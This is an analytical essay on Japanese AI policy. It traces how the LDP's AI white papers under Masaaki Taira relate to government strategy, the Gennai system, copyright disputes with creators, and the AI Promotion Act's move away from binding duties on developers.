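# Masaaki Taira and the Liberal Democratic Party's AI white papers in Japanese AI policy

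## Who Taira is and how a party white paper becomes government policy

Masaaki Taira is a member of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party, and has sat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, since 2005. In February 2023 he became chairman of the LDP's new Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs. The team writes what it calls AI white papers. The main ones date from April 2023, April 2024 and May 2026, and the last came from the party's AI and web3 Subcommittee, which Taira also chairs. White papers in Japan are usually ministry reports, but these are proposals from the party to its own government, and officials are not required to act on them.

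Japan has done much of what the white papers recommended. It set up a council on AI strategy in 2023, secured computing power for AI developers, and passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025. The party takes credit for these measures, but Japan also held the G7 presidency in 2023, the ministries had their own AI work under way, and Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, took a personal interest in AI.

A few terms recur in the papers. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Soft law means guidelines that firms follow voluntarily, while hard law means statutory duties that the state enforces. Japan has leaned towards soft law. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the country's policy as an agile, "soft-law approach". "Agile" here means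 that officials keep revising the rules as the technology changes and leave much to guidelines and to firms' own risk management.

### From the vegetable market to the Digital Agency

Before entering politics, Taira ran his family's fruit and vegetable wholesale company in Tokyo's Ota market. He became its third president in 1996, according to his official biography, the Digital Agency's *TAIRA Masaaki*. After seven years in parliament, he entered government in December 2012 as a parliamentary vice-minister for the economy. In September 2014 he moved to the Cabinet Office as state minister, the rank below a full minister. He was responsible for regional revitalisation, the "Cool Japan" export campaign and the National Strategic Special Zones, where the government relaxes national rules.

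Taira first dealt with the regulation of new technology through the zones. In February 2015, he announced that 33 local governments and 111 companies had submitted 70 proposals for trials of drones, self-driving vehicles, remote medicine and remote teaching, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of his press conference, *平内閣府副大臣記者会見要旨* (2015). One proposal came from the robotics firm ZMP, which wanted to run driverless taxis with Aichi prefecture. A study group would then decide which rules to relax for each project the government chose.

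This was a forerunner of the regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends some rules for a limited experiment and monitors the results. *国家戦略特別区域法の一部を改正する法律案*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's outline of a bill to create such sandboxes in the special zones, traces the idea to Britain and describes it as stronger checks afterwards in return for minimal regulation beforehand. The cabinet promised that bill in December 2017, after Taira's term with the zones had ended. His role in the sandbox itself is less clear, as is his role in Society 5.0, the government's name for a society that joins digital systems to everyday physical life. His website carries the Liberal Democratic Party's *経済構造改革戦略* (2017), a report that urged both, though this is stronger evidence of his interest than of his authorship.

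Taira returned to the Cabinet Office in 2019 with responsibility for IT policy, space, disaster management and administrative reform. In January 2022 he became chair of a party team on NFTs, tradable digital tokens recorded on a blockchain. The team published a white paper about two months later, on 30 March, and the AI team worked at the same speed the following year. The events company TEAMZ praises the NFT paper in its speaker biography, *Masaaki Taira*, as the work of politicians "without bureaucratic intervention", though a speaker biography is not a neutral source.

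Taira was Digital Minister under Shigeru Ishiba from 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025 (dates from Wikipedia, *Masaaki Taira*) and also held the cybersecurity portfolio. He has since returned to party work. He heads the LDP's cybersecurity strategy headquarters, is acting head of its Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society, and chairs the AI and web3 Subcommittee. He is also deputy chair of a team on AI and blockchain-based finance.

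### The party's calendar

Taira described the procedure on 26 April 2026 at the Tech for Impact Summit in Tokyo, to an audience that included many investors. According to the organiser's press release, PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026), he said that February and March are the time to plant ideas. The party's teams settle their policies by late April, before the Golden Week holidays. The LDP combines these into a growth strategy at the end of May, and the government issues its own strategy two or three weeks later. He advised the audience to read the party papers in spring, because the result is public by June.

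The first AI white paper kept roughly to this timetable. The party set up the team on 3 February 2023, just over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the team held seven hearings with academics and companies. The paper's summary, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), draws quite directly on these hearings and opens with remarks from three experts. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, expected AI to affect almost all white-collar work. Kazuto Ataka of Keio University predicted that machines would produce content without limit. Hiroaki Kitano, who headed Sony's computer science laboratory, ranked the change with the inventions of the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet.

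Most of the drafters were outsiders, and they worked while the hearings were going on. Lawyers from private firms volunteered for the team's working group. One of them, Hiroyuki Sanbe, reports in *AI White Paper* (2023), a notice from his law firm, that the draft contained his group's recommendations. The full draft, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), is dated 30 March, eight weeks after the team began. It called for a new national AI strategy. The other headings in the April summary were a stronger domestic base for developing AI, thorough use of AI in government, support for its use in business, and a new approach to regulation.

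Approval by the party's Policy Research Council turned the paper from one team's opinion into the position of the LDP. Taira announced online that both his AI paper and a companion paper on web3, the blockchain-based internet, were "now LDP policies". The approval counts for more than it might elsewhere, because LDP governments have long cleared their bills with the same council before sending them to parliament. On 9 May 2023 the team delivered both papers to Kishida at his official residence, according to a party notice that nishio (2023) reproduces in machine translation in *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy*. A week later the team's parent body issued a broader plan for digital government, the Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023).

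The government takes the last step when it issues a set of strategy documents each summer. In June 2023, its intellectual property plan addressed generative AI and creators' rights. Two years later, the AI Strategy Council reviewed the draft AI chapter of another of the documents, the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2025, which ministers intended as the groundwork for a national AI plan.

### Advisers on both sides

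The membership of the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of outside experts, helps explain how party ideas reach government. Matsuo chaired the council from its first meeting on 11 May 2023, two days after Kishida received the white paper, and was still chair in June 2025, when it met to discuss the newly passed AI Promotion Act. The Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) lists eight expert members. Three of them had already given the LDP their views or helped with its work: Matsuo, Kitano and Atsushi Okada, a lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto who had helped to draft for the party team.

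Akihisa Shiozaki, a member of the lower house, was the organiser inside the party. A CNET Japan report, which nishio translates in *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, gives his post as "executive director" of the project team. In that post he ran the team's secretariat, while Taira was chairman. He also explained the team's work in public, for instance at a technology conference in Tokyo in the summer of 2023, where he went through the party's proposals and the G7's plans for AI.

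The project team's most famous visitor was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who met the team on 10 April 2023, the same day he saw Kishida. Italy had just temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, instead announced shortly before Kishida's meeting that the government would consider using such systems if it could resolve the privacy and security concerns, as ThePrint reported in *Japan considers AI adoption like OpenAI Chat GPT*. Kishida and Altman then discussed the technology's merits and risks, including copyright infringement.

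Altman's offers to Japan were commercial. He told reporters that OpenAI was looking at opening an office there and expanding its Japanese-language services, according to the Taipei Times (2023). He also hoped to make the models better for Japanese language and culture, as Newshub reported in *OpenAI CEO considers opening office in Japan as its government eyes adoption* (2023). OpenAI followed through a year later, when it opened its Tokyo office and gave local businesses early access to a version of GPT-4 customised for Japanese.

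Altman's visit brought publicity and perhaps some confidence, but it came too late to set the agenda. The full draft of the white paper predates the visit by eleven days and already treats ChatGPT as the start of a new era that called for a national strategy. The summary followed on 13 April.

### How much the papers caused

The Liberal Democratic Party credits its AI white papers with a large influence on government policy. The second, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), calls the first the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI and reports that the government carried out most of its recommendations. *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) credits earlier editions with more results, including the AI Strategy Council, the purchase of computing resources, guidelines for business and the AI Promotion Act. At the Tokyo summit, Taira went further, saying, "When I create a PT (Project Team), it almost becomes national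 policy." These claims all come from the people whose influence is in question, so they need checking against the dates of the papers and policies.

The party called for a new strategy and a central body to direct it. The government created such bodies within weeks, but the first of them met before the party had formally delivered anything. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), records that an AI Strategy Team of officials from across the ministries met on 24 April under Hideki Murai, an adviser to Kishida, to discuss the use of ChatGPT in government and preparations for the G7. The expert council followed on 11 May, with Kishida attending. A panel of that kind takes more than two days to convene, so the formal delivery on 9 May was ceremonial. The draft of 30 March could still have prompted both bodies, since officials had more than three weeks to read it before the first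 meeting. The party's claim therefore fits the dates only if it refers to that draft.

The ideas overlap as well. On 26 May 2023 the AI Strategy Council issued *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理*, a provisional paper on the main questions in AI policy. In its summary, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）*, the members called for a bold strategy and for infrastructure that would let firms and researchers work freely, much as the party had. They also compared generative AI to the invention of the combustion engine, but that was Kitano's comparison, and he sat on the council. Shared advisers would produce this resemblance even if no one in government had read the white paper. The members also wrote that they were keeping the existing national strategy and principles on AI, which is hard to reconcile with a big bang.

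The party's claim to have shaped policy is weakest on international rules. *AI White Paper 2.0* lists Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative on rules for advanced AI, among the steps from proposal to policy. But Japan held the 2023 G7 presidency by rotation, and it had raised AI at the G7 before. In *AI ガバナンス協調への道筋* (2023), the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives recalled that Japan had put draft guidelines for AI research to G7 ministers in 2016. The institute was itself pressing for a common framework in March 2023. A summit was due in Hiroshima that May and G7 governments were worried about ChatGPT, so some initiative on AI was likely even without the LDP's paper.

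The link is firmer on the use of AI inside government, though it depends more on Taira's post as minister than on his paper. The 2023 summary gave the subject one of its five headings. In May 2025 the Digital Agency opened a generative AI environment to all its staff and issued guidelines for ministries that buy or use such systems. Japan's Cabinet Office gives both dates in *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of a council meeting that June. Taira was Digital Minister at the time, so he led the agency that could carry out his recommendation. That gave him real influence, but he would have had it without a white paper.

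The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025, also had more than one origin. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) identifies two early signs of legislation: a concept paper from the LDP in February 2024 and a paper from the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Team in May 2024. Both recommended new rules for large foundation models. The Act carries no penalties, so it matches the two papers loosely at best.

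The 2026 paper refers to three earlier editions. Two are from 2023 and 2024, so the third must have appeared between April 2024 and May 2026, presumably in the spring of 2025. The opening chapter of the 2026 paper gives neither the third edition's title nor its chair. Taira's own list of the teams he has launched includes 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026, but not 2025. He was a minister when the law passed, so whoever led the party's work that year was addressing a cabinet that included the founder of the series.

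It is easier to trace the party's phrases into government statements than to show that its papers caused government policy. The 2024 paper's subtitle set the aim of making Japan the most "AI-friendly" country in the world. At the June 2025 meeting, Taira's deputy at the Digital Agency used the slogan almost word for word, and Ishiba used his own variant, the easiest country in which to research, develop and deploy AI. In May 2026, the party's paper called for "Responsible and Agile Governance" and for society-wide "AX", or AI transformation, meaning the redesign of institutions on the premise that AI exists. Both expressions appear in the AI plan that Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) published in July, along with a passage on the value that humans should create, a main theme of the party's paper. The party's paper came first, as in the calendar Taira had described in April, but the government's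 plan followed in mid-July, about a month later than that calendar implied. The cabinet had also adopted its first AI Basic Plan the previous December, as the Asia Business Daily noted in *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, so the party already had a government text to draw on, and some of the borrowing may have gone the other way.

A better test would be a proposal so specific that nobody else was likely to make it, and Taira's best evidence of that kind comes from outside AI. Japanese companies that issued digital tokens and kept some had to value them at market prices at the end of each year. TEAMZ credits him with leading the party discussion that removed this rule for a company's own tokens from April 2023, and a year later for other firms' tokens that it holds for the long term. Nobody was pushing for that change at a summit. For AI, the party has published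 successes but no comparable list of the proposals that ministries rejected, so Taira's "almost" can't be checked.

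## The case for promoting AI first, and the objections of creators

The white papers' case for promoting AI rests largely on Japan's shortage of workers. The population is shrinking and ageing, and a country short of workers gains more from automation than one with labour to spare. If a hospital can't find nurses, software that writes up patient records frees time for care, while elsewhere it might only cut the wage bill. In its 2026 paper, the Liberal Democratic Party claims that Japan stands to gain more than any other country.

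Japan also lags in adopting AI. According to the same paper, the share of Japanese companies with a policy of actively using generative AI is about half that in the United States, Europe and China. Among firms with fewer than 100 employees, under a tenth use AI, and Japanese schools rank 54th of 55 countries in an OECD comparison. The paper also acknowledges a wide gap in investment. It blames managers who don't understand the technology or mistake it for "a magic wand", a lack of specialists, and reluctance to pay for trials with uncertain results. On this view, using too little AI is the greater danger for Japan, and delay increases that danger.

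The argument is weaker for office work. The drafters accept that AI agents will replace simple white-collar tasks, cite an OECD estimate that 27% of occupations face a risk of automation, and expect young, inexperienced workers to suffer most. They want displaced workers to retrain for jobs that are harder to automate. They propose to attract people to those jobs through publicity and better matching at public job centres but, oddly, propose nothing on pay.

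The 2024 slogan, "the world's most AI-friendly country", described a place that understands AI and makes it easy to research, develop and use. The 2026 goal of an "AI-driven nation" would require more of the state itself. The party's reason is agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks without instructions at each step. Such systems are beginning to place orders and file applications, but Japan's rules on identity checks, liability and tax are written for human applicants. The party therefore wants ministries to redesign their procedures, staffing and powers around AI. It proposes an "AI Extraordinary Commission" to review laws continually and a "Japan AX Sandbox" to test rules and technology together, much as Taira's special zones did a decade earlier.

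The government is working on a similar redesign. On 26 October 2026, officials showed its expert panel on AI a sketch of 2030 in which people receive benefits without having to apply, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). Ministers are due to settle the outline by the end of the year.

### Computing power, data and domestic models

The party wants the state to supply what private developers lack, including computing power and Japanese-language data. A public centre can buy computing power in bulk and share it among firms and universities. Japanese-language data is needed because the leading foreign developers train their models mostly on English. The Digital Agency has begun to assemble some for the government's own systems. Its list, in a February 2026 briefing, includes laws, parliamentary records and almost 80 years of the official gazette.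 The 2026 paper adds "data factories", where test robots would generate training data for other machines.

The party also wants the state to fund domestic models and to buy them. A ministry that buys from a Japanese start-up gives it revenue and a customer it can cite to other buyers. The 2026 paper cites a budget of ¥387.3 billion this fiscal year for a foundation model for robots and other machines. It also asks the government for about ¥1 trillion over five years for AI in scientific research, a figure Asia Business Daily reported in April.

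The party's view of domestic models has changed more than any other part of this programme. In 2023 it doubted that Japan could soon build a foundation model to compete with the foreign leaders. In November 2025, NTT presented its "fully domestic" language model, tsuzumi, to Taira's subcommittee. Japan could evidently build its own models, but the 2026 paper questioned how much that would achieve.

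The drafters use "sovereign AI" to mean owning a general-purpose model made in Japan, and "AI sovereignty" to mean keeping enough control over the whole chain, from chips and electricity to data, models and daily operation, that no foreign country or company can cut Japan off or dictate terms. They argue that Japan should secure systems it can control or replace for defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research. Elsewhere, they think firms should use the best technology in the world, whoever makes it, and they dismiss the alternative as "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism".

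The party wants some military command systems, for example, to connect to allies' advanced software, while Japan keeps control of the parts that store sensitive data and manage access. In cars, by contrast, the party fears dependence on foreign AI. Tesla and Britain's Wayve use AI that learns to drive from camera images and improves as it collects more driving data, so foreign systems could pull further ahead. The party wants the economy ministry, METI, to help Japanese carmakers share data and training facilities.

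AI sovereignty also has an offensive side, which the paper calls "strategic indispensability". Japanese firms hold 78% of the world market for photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used in making chips, and 53% of the market for silicon wafers. The reasoning is that if other countries can't build AI hardware without Japan, they have to treat it well. But this leverage depends on a credible threat to withhold supplies, and Japan would hardly want to threaten the United States, an ally whose models it also wants to use.

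The distinction is sensible, though the party doesn't apply it consistently. The same paper asks METI to have a foundation for AI agents by 2027 that matches the top models on an international index, which is close to the race it says Japan need not win. Otherwise, it favours concentrating on "vertical AI", built for a single industry, and "physical AI", which controls machines. This looks more promising, because Japan's factories and hospitals have know-how that foreign developers lack. However, the paper acknowledges that general-purpose models may eventually replace specialised ones, in which case owning a general-purpose model will matter more than it suggests.

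The government has taken the same direction. The AI Basic Plan that Japan's cabinet adopted in July 2026 names vertical and physical AI as the country's way to win.

### Gennai, the government's own AI system

Gennai is the main test of the idea that government should be the first customer. Civil servants use this portal to access several language models and small applications for administrative work, such as searching past answers to parliament. The name plays on "gen AI" and on Hiraga Gennai, an eighteenth-century inventor. The Digital Agency built the system in-house, and its staff of about 1,100 have had it since May 2025. In the first three months, 717 of them used the chat function and 378 used the drafting tool, according to the agency's usage report, デジタル庁 (2025).

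In one early use of AI, the agriculture ministry tested more than 20 hypotheses against about 8,000 replies to a survey of rice growers. By the Digital Agency's own estimate, AI did in about three days what would have taken one official two months, though the task suits the technology well.

In December 2025 Sanae Takaichi, who had succeeded Ishiba as prime minister, ordered that more than 100,000 officials be given access to the system from the following May. About 100,000 people had access on 29 May 2026, according to AiSeek's *政府AI「源内」、約18万人を対象に大規模実証を開始* (2026), a news summary. The official figure is now usually given as 180,000, which was the target for a trial running until March 2027. Staff have also been able to build and run their own AI agents since 20 October, according to 春夏冬's *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (2026).

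The benefits of Gennai are harder to measure than access to it. The Digital Agency received 6,439 replies to a staff survey in August and September 2026. Among those who used Gennai at least once a week, 71.7% were satisfied, and the agency estimated the average saving at about 1.83 hours a week, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). That is roughly 5% of a working week, which would be well worth having across the civil service. But the estimate relies on self-reports, and the satisfaction figure for weekly users leaves out people who stopped using it. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026) adds that 31.2% of respondents used the system rarely or never. Some staff complained of inaccurate answers, and others feared that work would shift from colleagues who can't use AI to those who can.

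Gennai will face a harder test in the 2027 fiscal year, when ministries are due to pay for it from their own budgets. The Digital Agency expects up to 280,000 regular users.

Taira's personal part is difficult to establish. As minister he was responsible for the agency's own trial and for the first step beyond it, a briefing for other ministries in August 2025 on plans to extend Gennai. The large rollout came after he left. Takaichi set the number and the date, and Taira's successor, Hisashi Matsumoto, announced the official launch on 6 March 2026, according to the record of his press conference, デジタル庁's *松本大臣記者会見(令和8年3月6日)* (2026). The agency's history of the project credits its own staff with building the system and quotes Takaichi's orders, but doesn't mention Taira. Gennai can fairly be called a product of his ministry, but there isn't enough evidence to call it his idea.

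Gennai also shows how far Japan still is from AI sovereignty. In October 2025 its chat function offered three models, one from Amazon and two from Anthropic, both American companies. The Digital Agency has since invited Japanese developers to supply models, and in May 2026 it gave Japan's autonomy in AI as the reason for using them. The party's 2026 paper presents Gennai as a working example of AI sovereignty because the government can choose among models without depending too much on one supplier. The cabinet's July plan, in an extract published by the Digital Agency, uses almost the same words. The wording may have come from officials, however, since the agency briefed Taira's subcommittee on Gennai on 1 April.

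### Where firms use AI least

The best available check on adoption across the economy is a July 2025 web survey of 96,156 workers, which the Cabinet Office presented to its expert panel this October. The researchers asked whether respondents' workplaces had introduced generative AI, counting trials and voluntary use as well as full adoption. 日本時事新聞 reports that 46.8% of respondents in information and communications said yes, compared with 38.5% in finance, 17.7% in construction, 12.4% in logistics and transport, and only 8.9% in health and care. In public administration, the share was 25.6%.

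The central claim of the case for promotion is that Japan gains most where workers are scarcest, but the survey found that those industries had the fewest workplaces using AI. The party could answer that this is why the state must help, and that care homes and building sites need robots more than chatbots. Both points have some force. The survey also predates the 2026 paper by ten months, so it can't show whether the newer policies work. But it suggests that making Japan friendly to AI had mostly helped industries where people already worked at screens. The Cabinet Office has set up a working group to look for better measures, including how far AI changes the way an organisation works.

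### What copyright law lets developers do

Japanese law gives developers unusually broad freedom to train models on other people's work. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a copyrighted work without permission, as far as necessary, if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example. Training normally qualifies because the developer uses a novel, for instance, to extract statistical patterns rather than to read for pleasure. The exception covers commercial developers as well as universities, and authors can't exclude their work just by objecting.

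The exception doesn't apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs in March 2024 adds that developers lose the exception if they train a model in order to reproduce the creative expression in particular works, since enjoyment is then one of their purposes. Ordinary copyright law governs what users generate and publish. A picture infringes if it resembles the protected expression in an earlier work and derives from it, but anyone may imitate a style.

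The party treats this freedom as an asset. The 2026 paper lists rules comparatively favourable to data use among Japan's strengths in vertical AI, and none of its proposals for creators would change Article 30-4.

The paper treats the rules on personal data more as an obstacle. It says that concern about privacy law makes firms reluctant to share the data that physical AI needs. When the paper came out in May 2026, parliament was considering an amendment to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. Japan's privacy regulator had earlier proposed relaxing the consent requirement where organisations use data only to produce statistics, a category that includes some AI development. The party urged the Cabinet Office to make full use of the amendment. Patients and customers could raise the same objection as creators, that others profit from their data without asking them.

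### The creators' case

Rights holders object that the test in Article 30-4, which is whether a work is used for enjoyment, leaves out competition from AI output. Users can ask a model for something similar to a manga it was trained on, and the result may compete with the artist. Parliament passed the article in 2018, before systems that could do this were in wide use. The artist receives no payment and usually can't find out whether the developer used the work. The dispute became more public in autumn 2025, when users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made clips resembling well-known Japanese characters.

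Voice actors have even less protection. Copyright doesn't cover a voice, because a voice is not a work. Performers have rights in their recordings, but a synthetic voice can imitate a performer without replaying any recording. Their remaining option is the right of publicity, which Japan's Supreme Court recognised in 2012 but limited to uses aimed essentially at exploiting a person's power to attract customers. A famous actor might win if an advertiser cloned their voice, but an unknown narrator who loses work to a clone would have a much weaker claim.

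The government addressed transparency with a set of principles for generative AI firms, which an expert panel approved on 18 August 2026. Firms that accept them should publish an outline of their training methods and data and avoid collecting material from pirate sites. If a rights holder is taking legal steps over a work, or supplies a link to a page carrying it, the firm should say whether its training data includes that work. Under certain conditions, users can also ask about the origin of what they generate. Firms must comply or explain why they don't, and the government will publish a list of those that sign up.

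Two days later *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, called the rules gutted. It complained that they have no legal force or penalties, and that each principle expressly avoids forcing firms to disclose sensitive information. Although *Akahata* speaks for an opposition party, its description is accurate. The lack of legal force matters because an author who sues over an AI-generated picture must show that it derives from the original, and proof that the original was in the training data would help a great deal. Under the principles, authors can get that proof only from firms that have volunteered to give it, which the firms with the most to hide have the least reason to do.

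### Licensing as the way out

The party had set out its own answer to creators three months earlier, in the 2026 paper. The party's subcommittee heard from a copyright clearance body, the publishing platform note and voice industry groups on 16 April. The paper argues that a lasting conflict between rights holders and AI firms would hollow out both industries, and that understaffed studios themselves need generative AI. It calls for more licensing and more enforcement, which it treats as complementary. It notes that lawsuits and licence deals have increased together abroad, while individual Japanese companies have rarely sued.

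Under the proposals, the government would draft model contracts and test technology for tracking data and dividing payments among rights holders. It would also find out what stops them from enforcing their rights. If an AI service often produced infringing material, the Cabinet Office would use its powers under the AI Promotion Act to ask the provider to explain its training data and prevent further infringement. To protect people's voices, ministries would raise awareness of the right of publicity and consider whether performers need a new law.

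This is a more serious answer than the August principles, but it doesn't settle what developers would pay. A developer has little reason to buy a licence for training that Article 30-4 already allows free of charge. It might pay for unpublished material, well-organised data, or permission to generate a famous character, but those deals favour large publishers and studios. An illustrator whose style a model has already learned from her public portfolio has little to sell. The paper promises smoother payment to rights holders who are "positively disposed to licensing". It offers those who would rather refuse only better enforcement of their rights, which mostly don't cover training.

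## Guidelines or binding law: from the 2024 draft to the 2026 amendment plan

Taira's project team had considered binding rules for AI from the start, before creators in Japan wanted them. In its 2023 white paper, the team warned that Japan would isolate itself if its rules were completely different from those of Europe and the United States. It named three areas where the country might need legislation: human rights, national security and democratic processes.

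The team went further in its 2024 paper. It based its policy on voluntary guidelines, because it expected rigid rules to lag behind the technology. But it also asked the government for a minimal legal framework for models that carry extremely high risks, and for a review of whether existing laws on medicine, finance and self-driving cars were adequate for cases where AI fails. The team saw no conflict between these measures and promoting AI, since it expected people to use AI more readily if they thought it was safe.

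The government published the voluntary part, the AI Guidelines for Business, in April 2024. In them, it asks firms that develop, provide or use AI to assess and reduce their own risks. In keeping with agile governance, ministries can revise the guidelines without parliamentary approval, and they had reached version 1.2 by March 2026, as One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) notes in *日本の AI 法制*.

### What the 2024 draft would have required

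On 16 February 2024, five volunteers from the team's working group (four lawyers and a law professor) proposed the legal part, which they called the "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI (tentative name)". Their slides, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), outline a law and leave many choices open.

The drafters started from what could go wrong if Japan alone had no AI law. In one scenario, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process launches a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In another, something goes wrong with an American or European model, and its developer deals first with the authorities that have legal powers over it. The Japanese government then gets less information, and later.

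The draft law would apply only to state-designated developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes. It would leave out small models and start-ups, according to a newsletter from the law firm Atsumi & Sakai, *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024). The drafters hadn't decided how to measure scale but suggested the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) or the amount of training data. They also hadn't decided whether officials would designate firms on their own initiative or wait for firms to notify them, or whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

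Designated developers would have seven duties. They would have to test their models in high-risk areas, using both their own testers and outside ones, and share information about risks with the government and other firms. They would have to protect unreleased models against theft and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They would also have to tell users when they are using generative AI, publish what their models can and can't do, and promote research on the risks to society.

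Almost all of this came from voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies had made to the US government in 2023. The drafters left out only an eighth item, a promise to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The big American developers would have had to do little beyond what they had already promised, but a government would have been able to check whether they did it.

The statute would set out the duties in general terms, and firms or industry bodies would turn them into detailed standards, such as how often to test. This approach, called co-regulation, was modelled on Japan's law on large online platforms. Developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as Japan AISI, the state's AI safety institute. Officials would publish their assessments and could ask for corrections. After a breach or an incident, they could also demand reports and inspect premises.

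The draft ended with fines and criminal penalties but set no amounts, and it is unclear what would trigger them. One slide lists breaches of the reporting duty and of orders, while the summary at the end refers to breaches of duties in general, which could include failing to test a model properly. According to Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, the party planned to ask for a law that year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI.

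### Why the duties disappeared

Parliament passed a very different law in May 2025. The AI Promotion Act has 28 articles. According to One Asia Lawyers, only Article 7 is effectively addressed to companies, and it requires those that use AI in their business to cooperate with government policy. Under Article 13, the government prepares guidelines in line with international norms, and it issued these guidelines in December 2025. Under Article 16, it gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and offers firms guidance and advice.

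The Act leaves out nearly all of the 2024 draft's enforcement provisions. The state doesn't designate developers, and no firm has to test its models or file regular reports. Officials can investigate, but they can't compel answers or order a firm to change anything, and the Act has no penalties. The Act keeps much more of the draft's opening part, on promoting the use of AI, and provides for a national plan and a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet.

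The government at first left open the possibility of binding duties. In its May 2024 paper, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) discussed developers of high-impact, high-risk AI separately and argued that innovation needed suitable guardrails. An expert study group took up the question in July. By December it had concluded that the law should regulate only where the government couldn't expect firms to act voluntarily, as Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). The group also warned that excessive regulation could hold back innovation. Ishiba called for a bill the same day.

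The experts knew the draft well. According to AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), three of its five authors attended that December meeting: Atsushi Okada for the AI Strategy Council, and Naoto Ikegai and Keiji Tonomura for the study group. The most likely explanation is that the members expected the leading developers to cooperate and wanted the state to gather information before it imposed duties. Their interim report recommended further work on the legal system to deal with future risks, so they had postponed binding duties rather than ruled them out.

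American politics may have played a part. The 2024 drafters had argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards hard law. Donald Trump won the election in November 2024 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI the following January, which removed one of their main examples. The study group had already chosen its approach by then, but it could probably foresee the revocation once Trump had won.

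Taira's part in the Act was smaller than the white papers suggest. He chaired the team that asked for legislation in 2024 and sat in the cabinet that sent the bill to parliament. But Minoru Kiuchi was the minister in charge, and the bill followed the study group's report. The party can fairly take credit, as it does in the 2026 paper, for the decision to legislate, but the Act left out the binding duties that made the 2024 proposal distinctive.

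### Investment against public opinion

The government justified the bill with two sets of figures, both in the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill. One set shows how far Japan lagged behind other countries. Private investment in AI in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, the twelfth highest in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

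Supporters of soft law argue that a country this far behind should not frighten off developers. They can also argue that nobody knows how to write a lasting statute about AI. The 2024 drafters considered measuring models by their number of parameters. By October 2026, one of the government's advisers was warning that even computing power, the measure used in European and Californian law, would not be enough, because developers would need less and less of it. A law that binds the wrong models does harm without making anyone safer, and guidelines are easier to correct.

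The other set comes from a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation. The share was 67% in the United States, 65% in Germany and 56% in China. Only 13% in Japan thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, compared with 30% in the United States, 39% in Germany and 74% in China. Supporters of binding law can argue that this distrust is one reason the Japanese use AI so little. The 2024 white paper lists worry about risks and regulation among the things that hold organisations back.

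The investment argument is weak against a law as narrow as the 2024 draft. Japan fell behind while it had no AI law, and the draft would mostly have bound large foreign companies. The measurement problem is real, but the drafters could have addressed it by leaving thresholds to regulations that ministries can revise. The survey also has limits, since KPMG's researchers collected the answers in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and people who want regulation don't necessarily want fines. Still, it was odd to cite 77% support for regulation in favour of a law that regulates so little.

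The government received 4,557 public comments on the interim report in four weeks, 93% of them from individuals, according to the secretariat's summary of the consultation. Those individual comments came from 1,868 people, many of whom sent more than one, so they are better evidence of strong feeling than of what most people wanted.

### Sora 2 and a law without penalties

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, four weeks after the AI Promotion Act took full effect. At first, rights holders had to opt out to keep their characters out of the system. Kiuchi asked the company not to infringe copyright. Taira, in his last weeks as Digital Minister, wanted OpenAI to seek permission first. He hoped it would do so voluntarily, but raised the possibility of using the Act if it didn't. At the end of October, CODA, an association of Japanese content companies, asked OpenAI to stop training on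 its members' works without permission.

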